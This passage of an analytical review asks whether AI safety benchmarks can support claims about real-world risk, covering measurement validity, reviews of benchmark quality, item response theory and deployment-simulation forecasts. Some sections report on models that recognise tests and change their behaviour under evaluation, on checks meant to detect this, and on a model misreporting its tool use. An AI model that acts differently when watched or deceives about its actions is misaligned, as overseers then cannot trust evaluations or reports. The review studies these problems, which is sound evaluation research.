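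A benchmark that doesn't measure risk may still be a valid measure of something else, such as a chatbot's propensity to comply with harmful requests. That propensity is a property of the chatbot that could cause its scores, and it is also one of the causes of risk. Similarly, a barometer measures air pressure, and people can use it to forecast storms because they have separate evidence about how pressure and storms are related.

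Risk may also not be the right kind of attribute. For Kaplan and Garrick, a probability expresses what someone knows, so two competent analysts with different information can assign the same chatbot different risks. It would be odd to say that their information caused the chatbot's answers. A frequency, such as the number of scams per year on a particular marketplace, is less of a problem because it exists whether or not anyone estimates it.

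The *Standards*' more permissive definition allows a risk interpretation to be valid if other evidence supplies what the score lacks. The two camps would disagree about whether to call the result a measurement or a forecast, but both would need evidence from outside the benchmark about users and setting.

A tester can narrow the gap between a score and a risk level by sampling from real use. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) recommends describing a measurement as the amount of some concept in instances from a stated population. If the concept is "advice that helps with fraud" and the population is one marketplace's conversations in March, the result varies with how many fraudsters took part in those conversations, but it doesn't measure what they did with the advice.

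### An argument for "this system is low risk"

A version of this sentence specific enough to test is "this assistant, used by this marketplace for a year, poses a low risk of fraud losses to buyers". The table sets out an argument for this claim, following Kane's approach. Extrapolation takes up three rows because it involves several inferences here. The last row covers the consequences of the label itself.

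| Inference | Assumption | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from responses to a violation rate | The judges apply the rules correctly, and the rules pick out answers that could help a fraudster | People who don't know which system wrote each response check a sample; fraud investigators review the rules | Usable fraud advice passes because it comes with a warning |
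| Generalisation: from these prompts to others of the same kind | The prompts fairly represent a defined pool, and the system has not trained on them | Fresh prompts and repeated runs give about the same rate | The rate on fresh prompts is several times higher |
| Extrapolation to behaviour in use | Real fraudsters get harmful answers about as often as the tester did, and the product behaves like the system in the test | Reviewers mark a sample of real conversations with the finished product | Fraudsters usually succeed by rewording a refused request |
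| Extrapolation to exposure | The marketplace receives about as many fraudulent requests as the forecast assumes | Analysts count them in a random sample of logs | The share of fraudulent requests rises tenfold after launch |
| Extrapolation to harm | Analysts know roughly how much loss the answers add, including rare large losses | Trials compare people with and without the assistant; investigators trace actual losses | A kind of answer that is rare in the test causes most of the losses |
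| Decision: from losses to the word "low" | The losses fall below a limit that suits this use | Someone accountable sets the limit in advance, with reasons, after consulting those who bear the losses | The limit merely reflects what existing systems achieve |
| Use of the label | Readers do not act on the label in ways that raise the risk | Researchers test how buyers understand it and watch what they do | The marketplace drops its own fraud checks because of the label |

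Most of these findings would show that the risk is unknown, not that it is high, but that is enough to make a claim of low risk unjustified. Some errors overstate the risk. If fraudsters do just as well without the assistant, the benchmark makes the assistant look more dangerous than it is.

No single organisation is likely to have all the evidence. A benchmark publisher can support the first two inferences from its own data, but the marketplace has the logs, fraud investigators may know about the losses, and the buyers who lose money have a strong claim to a say in setting the limit. A publisher that calls a score "low risk" without collecting evidence from anyone else has therefore supported at most two of the seven inferences.

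Checking a sample of the marketplace's logs could make the forecast of harmful answers more precise than testing more prompts would. With 12,000 prompts, a violation rate of 1% is already uncertain by only about a fifth in either direction. But if the marketplace knows only that between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 requests are fraudulent, the forecast is uncertain by a factor of ten. Testing 100,000 more prompts would not reduce that factor, because the results would not show how common fraudulent requests are.

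The inference to harm depends on uplift, which a randomised trial can measure for its participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three conclusions that readers of such trials tend to conflate: that access to AI caused the difference, that the trial measured the outcome people care about, and that the result holds for other people, tasks or versions of the system. A trial in which volunteers write more convincing scam messages with AI might establish only the first, because the messages might not earn more money and professional fraudsters might not need the help.

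Calling a risk "low" requires justifying the threshold as well as the measurement. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not fit the context or the consequences of mistakes. It recommends that stakeholders agree on how much risk is acceptable before they look at the evidence. The trial version of MLCommons' benchmark, by contrast, based most of its thresholds on the performance of reference models.

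A claim of low risk doesn't require a good benchmark score. A chatbot that fails half of a benchmark's fraud prompts may pose very little risk of fraud if only ten trusted employees can use it. That conclusion would depend on the chatbot's limited exposure, so it would not apply to a marketplace with millions of requests.

### What a comparison can leave out

A purely comparative claim needs much less support. A tester who says that one system broke fewer rules than another on a given set of prompts has to defend only the scoring. A tester who extends the claim to other prompts of the same kind also has to defend the generalisation. Neither claim requires evidence about exposure, harm or the limit for "low" risk.

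However, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attempts to make AI systems misbehave, argues that using the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. If an attacker develops trick prompts against one chatbot and then tries the same prompts on another, the first will probably look worse because the prompts were made for it. If the attacker instead spends a day adapting prompts to each chatbot, the prompts will differ but the comparison may be fairer.

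A system can be safer than another on this test without being less risky in use. If both systems would receive exactly the same requests, the number of requests and the limit for acceptable losses cancel out of the comparison. But one system's violating answers may still lead to more harm because they are more useful to criminals.

The mix of requests can also change how two systems compare. Suppose system A fails on 1% of fraud prompts and 3% of medical prompts, and system B does the reverse. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives both a violation rate of 2%. But a marketplace might receive nine harmful requests about fraud for every one about medicine, in which case A would fail on 1.2% of them and B on 2.8%. On a health site with the opposite mix, those rates would be reversed, so the benchmark's equal scores, though accurate, would mislead either site's operator.

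### Why a grade cannot show "half the risk"

Even a valid measurement supports only some kinds of arithmetic. Measurement theorists commonly distinguish four types of scale, a scheme that the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced in 1946:

| Scale | What the values show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which category something belongs to | Fraud, hate, privacy |
| Ordinal | Order | Poor, Fair, Good |
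| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and proportions, because zero means none | Dollars lost, violations counted |

AILuminate's grades are ordinal. Very Good is better than Good, but the grades don't show by how much. If the reference system breaks the rules 2% of the time, a chatbot at 1.0% earns Very Good and one at 1.1% earns Good, though their rates are almost the same. Chatbots at 0.2% and 2.9% would also earn Very Good and Good, but the second breaks the rules over fourteen times as often as the first.

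Averages of grades are no better. Suppose one chatbot is Excellent on one hazard and Poor on another, while a second chatbot is Good on both. If a buyer numbers the grades from 1 (Poor) to 5 (Excellent), both chatbots average 3. If the buyer numbers them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 instead, the first averages 5 and the second 2. Both numberings preserve the order of the grades, so we can't tell from the grades alone which average is right. Risk levels have the same limitation, because calling one risk "low" and another "medium" doesn't mean the second is twice as large.

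The violation rate is on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that one chatbot broke rules half as often as another, but this doesn't mean it poses half the risk. In the marketplace example from the first section, one violating answer out of 100 caused most of the year's losses. If a developer prevented the other 99, violations would fall by 99%, but the expected loss would fall by only about 8%, from $54,500 to $50,000.

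Expected loss in dollars supports a statement such as "half the expected loss", but "half the risk" is still less clear. If risk is Kaplan and Garrick's full list of triplets, "half" has no meaning until someone chooses a number to summarise the list, and different summaries can rank the same two systems differently.

### How researchers have applied this theory to AI

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computer systems, including COMPAS, a tool used in US courts that scores defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, supplied much of what the April 2024 version of the MLCommons benchmark lacked. It defined reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years, and it described the scores as estimates based on known rates among similar offenders.

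Jacobs and Wallach object that arrests are a flawed measure of crime, because police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders, and racist policing affects who gets arrested. A tool could therefore predict arrests well and still misstate the risk of crime. They add that agreement with other arrest-based tools would give false reassurance, because all of them would share the mistake. AI developers could make the same mistake by validating a risk label against incident reports, which depend on who notices and reports a problem. Two benchmarks that use the same judge model could also agree because they share that model's errors.

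Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree with seven aspects, from whether the measurements look plausible to what happens when people use them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, build on that work. They separate four levels:

1. the background concept, meaning everything that people understand by a word;
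2. the systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects it to observable things;
3. the measurement instruments, such as instructions for annotators and scoring rules;
4. the measurements themselves.

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Their examples are two widely used stereotype tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which left crowdworkers to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. A benchmark that goes straight from "risk" to a violation rate makes the same jump. To work out the second level, its builders would have to say whose losses count, over what period, and how they weigh many small harms against one large one. People who know nothing about machine learning could join that discussion, which Wallach and colleagues see as one of the main advantages of their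 scheme.

An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), listed "risks" among the things the framework could help measure. The 2025 abstract lists capabilities, behaviours and impacts instead. Behaviours are easier to find in a system's outputs than risks.

Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim someone wants to make, and ask whether it concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the test. Their main example is GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. High accuracy is reasonable evidence that a system can answer such questions, weaker evidence that it can answer science questions in other formats, and weaker still that it has general reasoning ability.

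This distinction is useful for risk because rewording a claim can move it from one kind to the other. "This model is low risk" is about a construct. It could be narrowed to a claim about a criterion, such as "Buyers on this marketplace will lose less than $100,000 this year to scams planned with the assistant," which is easier to support and to prove wrong. Investigators could check the narrower claim, though with difficulty, and the most important evidence would be whether benchmark scores predict such losses.

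Jacobs and Wallach include prediction within construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep it separate, so a test that reliably predicts an outcome can be valid for that use even if nobody agrees on what it measures. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) goes further and argues that work on AI safety should put predictive validity first. For a claim about one deployment, the separate treatment seems better, because a marketplace needs an accurate forecast of fraud more than it needs a theory of harmlessness. The theory becomes important when the marketplace's product or users change, because the old correlations may no longer hold.

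They also differ on what to do with a flawed test. Wallach and colleagues offer a procedure for getting from a concept to an instrument, which suits people building a new benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues also want to help people who have to use existing benchmarks, and suggest looking for narrower claims that an imperfect test can support. AILuminate, for example, might support a comparison between chatbots but not a risk label.

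Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on work by Salaudeen and colleagues, reduces the method to three questions: what is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? Biosecurity researcher Steph Batalis proposes much the same approach in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), explaining that a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone work out why a real experiment failed.

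Stanford HAI focuses on claims about capabilities and notes that the framework can also be applied to risks. The third question is much harder to answer for risks, because a capability claim is usually only about the system, while a risk claim is also about the people who use it, the people it might hurt and the safeguards between them. A policymaker who asked only whether the test prompts resembled real ones would miss most of the argument in the table above.

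A risk label is hardest to justify for harms that have not happened yet. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to assess evidence that AI agents could escape human control. It leaves out criterion validity because no established measure exists to compare the evaluations with. A marketplace can eventually check a "low risk" label against its fraud losses, but the same label on a model's risk of escaping control has to rest on evidence about constructs, such as a tendency to deceive, and on a theory of how those constructs would lead to harm.

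## What do reviews of existing safety benchmarks find?

Few published safety benchmarks come with the evidence needed to support a claim about risk. Researchers have examined this by reading the papers behind hundreds of benchmarks and by running dozens of benchmarks on the same models to see which scores correlate.

### What the benchmarks test and how they score it

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks using a scheme from risk management that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

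| Kind of risk | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | A fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 |
| Anticipated but not yet understood | An automated search for new jailbreaks | 33 |
| Documented by researchers but rarely treated as a safety problem | Data unlike the data the system was trained on | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Several AI systems interacting, to see what emerges | 2 |

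Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% cover risks that are already known and understood. This is partly because testers need a fixed list of prompts to compare systems, and nobody can write a prompt for a danger they haven't thought of. A good score is therefore no evidence about unforeseen scenarios, which Kaplan and Garrick included in their definition of risk. Only 72 of the benchmarks come with a statement of what they miss.

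Severity is mostly missing too. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and the levels are justified in just 14 of these, for example with a citation to earlier research or an industry standard. The rest rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. So about 7% of the benchmarks have a reasoned scale for severity, one of the two components of risk. The test conditions are also narrow, as 68% of the benchmarks use single exchanges with no follow-up.

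Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and call their counts "indicative trends rather than precise measurements". The counts also give an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that many companies use. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, places only seven in its "Popular" tier. The counts are therefore better evidence of what researchers publish than of what developers rely on.

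Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, have similar gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 of these tests. Only two weight failures by severity, and no one has validated the results of any of them against incidents in real deployments. Twenty-four measure safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent could do well on them by doing very little.

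### Definitions, samples and statistics

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks of all kinds. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 522. A team of 29 experts then excluded some of these and coded the remaining 445. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, or about 36, were about alignment, the category that includes harmlessness.

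Most of the papers (78.2%) define what their benchmark is supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Therefore, only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely accepted definition. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items. Random sampling lets a tester generalise from the test prompts to a larger pool. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easily available, was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several in another 27.0%.

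Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers can't easily tell whether a difference in scores is due to chance. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

These figures have weaknesses. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies and industry groups release without submitting them to a conference. Most of the benchmarks it covered test abilities such as reasoning or coding, so safety benchmarks could be better or worse than the averages.

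The findings fit those of a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), that review identified nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including misaligned incentives and the gaming of tests.

### BenchRisk: a score for benchmarks

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* introduces BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks on the risk that they will mislead someone who relies on them, for example to decide whether a chatbot is safe to deploy. The BenchRisk team read the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks, including some that test only coding or mathematics. They listed 57 "failure modes", or ways a benchmark could mislead its users, and 196 mitigations.

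Each failure mode has a severity *s* between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1. Each mitigation that a benchmark's authors have adopted reduces the severity, the likelihood or both by a set fraction. If *s*′ and *l*′ are the values after all the mitigations, the benchmark earns

points = s − (s′ × l′)

If developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can keep adjusting a system until it scores well. BenchRisk gives this failure mode a severity of 0.8. MLCommons restricts access to AILuminate's official test, and BenchRisk treats such restrictions as reducing the failure mode's likelihood by 70%, to 0.3. AILuminate therefore gets 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, gets no points for this failure mode.

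The team adds up the points in each of five areas: how well a benchmark covers its subject, how correct its results are, how consistent they are, how well users can understand them, and how long the benchmark stays useful. It rescales the totals so that 100 means the mitigations have removed all the known risk. AILuminate came first with an average of 74, while MLCommons' trial version scored 41. On longevity, 24 of the 26 benchmarks scored 28 or less, mostly because academics publish their test data.

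A BenchRisk score is in effect a weighted checklist of good practices. Experts estimated the severities and the effects of the mitigations, and the starting likelihood of 1 is a worst-case assumption. Nobody counted how often readers of a benchmark had drawn the wrong conclusion. The formula also treats mitigations as independent, so two that each halve a likelihood reduce it to a quarter even if they work in much the same way. A score of 74 therefore doesn't mean that users are 74% less likely to be wrong. The BenchRisk team compared longevity scores with how quickly models had improved on seven of the benchmarks, but considered seven too few to support a conclusion.

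Five of the co-authors separately assessed BBQ, the test of bias, to see whether different people would give the same scores. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce, was 0.53, usually considered moderate. The check covered only BBQ and measured agreement about whether each mitigation was in place. It did not test whether other experts would choose the same severities.

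BenchRisk shares at least one author with each of AILuminate, its trial version and BBQ. Their developers entered the scores for these three benchmarks themselves, and the BenchRisk team confirmed them. The paper discloses this and argues that authors know their own benchmarks best. That is true, but they also have an interest in the result. The trial version's low score suggests that they weren't simply flattering their own work. Even so, AILuminate's first place would be more convincing if outsiders had scored it.

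### Do safety scores track general ability?

Running the benchmarks can reveal problems that their documentation does not. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety scores simply reflect how capable a model is. They combined results from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

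| Safety benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Giving the answer that the text supports | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
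| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

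A benchmark can be relevant to risk even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A chatbot that knows more medicine should recommend fewer dangerous doses by mistake. But the same knowledge can help someone who wants to poison people, so a company could report rising scores on TruthfulQA while the risk of misuse also rose. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that more capable systems cause fewer accidents but can do more harm when misused.

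The correlation also does not show that capability causes the scores, because companies that can afford to train more capable models may spend more on safety training too. The models in the study, such as Llama 3, are long out of date, and the relationship may have changed since.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) provides some evidence that the link between capability and safety has weakened. Among 21 earlier models, the more capable ones tended to misbehave less in its test scenarios, with a correlation of −0.45. Among 19 newer models, the correlation nearly disappeared, at 0.07. The samples are small, so the change could be due to chance. The paper shows more clearly that capability alone does not determine safety scores, since three models with similar capability scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 on safety.

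*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. It found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be biased or just bad at reasoning, which could explain the correlation. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so readers may mistake better reasoning for less bias.

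### Item response theory

Psychologists have a more detailed method for working out what a test measures. Item response theory assumes that a person's answers depend partly on an underlying ability and partly on the questions. In the version used for AI safety, the models are the test takers and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that a model with ability θ responds safely to a prompt is

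P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the prompt's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination *a* is how sharply the prompt separates models above that level from those below it. For example, if a prompt has a difficulty of 1, a model with an ability of 2 will respond safely 88% of the time when the discrimination is 2, but only 62% when the discrimination is 0.5. A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that best fit the responses.

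*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) applied item response theory to six benchmarks. On each one, the estimated abilities ranked the models in almost the same order as the plain percentage of safe responses. The method is more useful when most models get nearly full marks. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% look similar, but they correspond to violation rates of 4.3% and 0.1%, and the estimated abilities were far apart.

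*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare benchmarks with one another. The UK's AI Security Institute, where two of the four authors work, published the study that August. It covers eight benchmarks and 192 models, 134 of which had the complete results needed for the main analysis. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying factors that could explain why some scores go together.

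One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, which counts against a single quality called "safety". Three factors explained 77%:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the study scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (misconceptions); Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) | A text-comparison model; a classifier |
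| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests); Health-ORSC (health requests) | Matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard loads negatively on the first factor, because models that refuse a larger share of harmful requests also tend to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77.

One version of a standard statistical check supported three factors and another supported two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between them. They also describe the factor names as summaries of which benchmarks group together, not as validated concepts.

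The factors may also partly reflect differences in how the benchmarks were scored. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet those five are spread across all three factors. The scoring methods line up with the factors more closely. Language models scored every benchmark in the first group, other kinds of trained model scored every one in the second, and phrase matching scored every one in the third. Desai and colleagues found signs of such an effect in tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a format and scoring method predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same thing.

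Even if later studies found the same three factors, none of those factors would measure risk. A factor describes how models differ, so it can miss a danger that they all share. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model scored the same, because such prompts can't distinguish between models. If every model had given usable instructions for making nerve gas in response to a prompt, they would have removed that prompt from the analysis.

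A prompt's difficulty also doesn't measure severity, because a prompt is difficult if many models respond to it unsafely, whether the request is for an insult or a weapon. Ability estimates, like violation rates, contain no information about exposure or harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't claim that the factors predict safety in deployment, and write that serious safety claims would require evidence of predictive validity.

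The method can, however, help testers check whether a score reflects a model's usual behaviour. If a model fails easy prompts but passes hard ones, that unlikely pattern may mean it is behaving differently for the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this check on models they had instructed to be extra cautious because they were being evaluated. They set it to wrongly flag 10% of honest models. It detected over 90% of cases when the models were extra cautious on only some prompts, but only 35% when they were extra cautious on all of them, because the responses then looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model. Adding a comparison with the model's past results raised detection to at least 94% in both situations. The researchers did not test models trained to evade the first check.

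### What can a flawed benchmark still be used for?

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* acknowledges that many benchmark authors never meant to inform decisions about deployment. It adds that some changes that would make a benchmark more reliable for such decisions would make it less useful to science. Keeping the prompts secret, for example, protects the test but stops other researchers from checking the work. This is a good defence of benchmark authors, but not of a company that cites a research benchmark as evidence that its product is safe.

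Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the papers acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. But people who quote a score can easily leave out the disclaimer. BBQ, for instance, tests for stereotyping with ambiguous questions and includes clear ones only as a comparison. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety.

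The best defence of these benchmarks is that even one with many faults may still rank models correctly. Some benchmarks do agree with each other. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which different teams wrote, had a correlation of 0.89. A buyer who wants the model that refuses the most harmful requests would get much the same answer from either.

That agreement is not typical. Desai and colleagues found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between pairs of benchmarks were close to zero or negative. The grouping of benchmarks by concept was the researchers' own. They also point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts that don't correlate with each other, in which case both tests in a pair could be sound. But a buyer looking for the "least biased"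 model would still get different answers from different tests.

Combining benchmarks into an overall ranking doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. If most of the tests reward refusals, a developer can raise a model's rank by making it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless questions about medicines. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

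## Do benchmark results predict what happens outside the test?

There is little direct evidence that safety benchmarks predict what happens when people use a system. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which compared forecasts with later rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Its conventional safety tests did little better than chance at forecasting whether a problem would grow or shrink. For worse harms, such as a biological attack, researchers can only study whether AI helps people with some of the steps. In a large laboratory trial, novices using AI models that outscored experts on biology tests did not clearly outperform novices without them.

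### Rates in tests and rates in use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to find out how well OpenAI could predict a new model's misbehaviour before releasing it. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as sexual material, and misconduct, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used.

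OpenAI's existing method relies on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The new method, deployment simulation, starts from a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. The researchers cut each conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then checks the reply for misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare the misbehaviour they forecast with what occurred.

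The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. On the kinds that both methods cover, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. These percentages rest on a small number of cases, because there were only nine such kinds of misbehaviour and a few releases. Challenging Prompts came from real users, an advantage that many benchmarks lack. They may have done badly because OpenAI selected them for the failures of earlier models, and a new model can fail in other ways.

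Williams and colleagues also forecast the rates themselves. Over 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a forecast of no change would also correlate well with the outcome if some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the one release whose results the researchers had not looked at when they fixed their forecasts, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It beat that assumption on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a warning about these larger changes, but they don't know in advance which rates will change that much.

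The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated product and the real one, such as how the tools worked. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the method, but it suggests that benchmarks may predict real-world rates poorly when they test a model without the product around it.

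The real rates also often varied more within one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. A single test score can't match a rate that changes from week to week.

The study also used one grader to mark both the forecasts and the outcomes, so they share its mistakes, much as the crime-prediction tools that Jacobs and Wallach discuss share the flaws of arrest data. Better simulation wouldn't fix this. The study therefore shows that OpenAI can partly predict what its grader will flag in ChatGPT. The researchers did not follow users to find out whether anyone came to harm, and they left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

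Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to publish. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable. MLCommons, which rejected real prompts for AILuminate largely on privacy grounds, could run a similar check with such data.

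Companies already monitor their products closely, but mostly for purposes other than safety. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that figures on clicks, speed, customer retention and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals. They don't show, for example, whether it helps users check its answers, so they can't validate a safety claim based on a benchmark.

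Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Testing an unreleased agent on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate those systems' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with its coding agent. Another model tried to tell the imitation from the real record. At first it mistook the imitation for the real record only 11.6% of the time, but this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitator extra material such as the original code. For a model already in use, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. These results are good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but forecasting how a new agent will behave is a harder test.

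### Do models recognise tests?

A test predicts behaviour in real use poorly if the model recognises it as a test and acts differently. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used two monitors to check the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote as it worked, one for explicit statements that it was in a test and the other for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it was being overseen.

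| | Tests for scheming and cheating | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classified the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning stated that this was a test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning showed metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy was just as good at spotting ordinary coding and mathematics tests. It seemed to rely mostly on their format. Many of its false alarms in real conversations involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

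These figures show that the model could recognise tests, but not how much its behaviour changed as a result. The monitors judged that reasoning about the test affected the model's decisions more often in the scheming and cheating tests than in simulated deployments. That judgement depends on the model's written reasoning being honest and complete, which Williams and colleagues warn may not remain true of future models. Tests could also either understate or overstate risk, because a model might be unusually careful in a test or might treat an artificial scenario as a puzzle in which nobody can get hurt.

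This comparison included no tests like AILuminate, which is a list of short harmful requests. Such requests may be harder for a model to distinguish from real ones, so the figures in the table don't apply to AILuminate. A benchmark publisher could test whether a model can tell the difference by mixing its prompts with real conversations and asking the model to sort them.

### Does a high virology score mean that people can do more harm?

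Tests of dangerous knowledge raise a different problem. Even if a model gives the same answers in use as in the test, the people who receive them may be unable to act on them.

The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) of 2025, which asks about laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment failed. This knowledge has both useful and harmful applications, though the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses a format in which a model must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing has at most a 1 in 16 chance of getting a question right.

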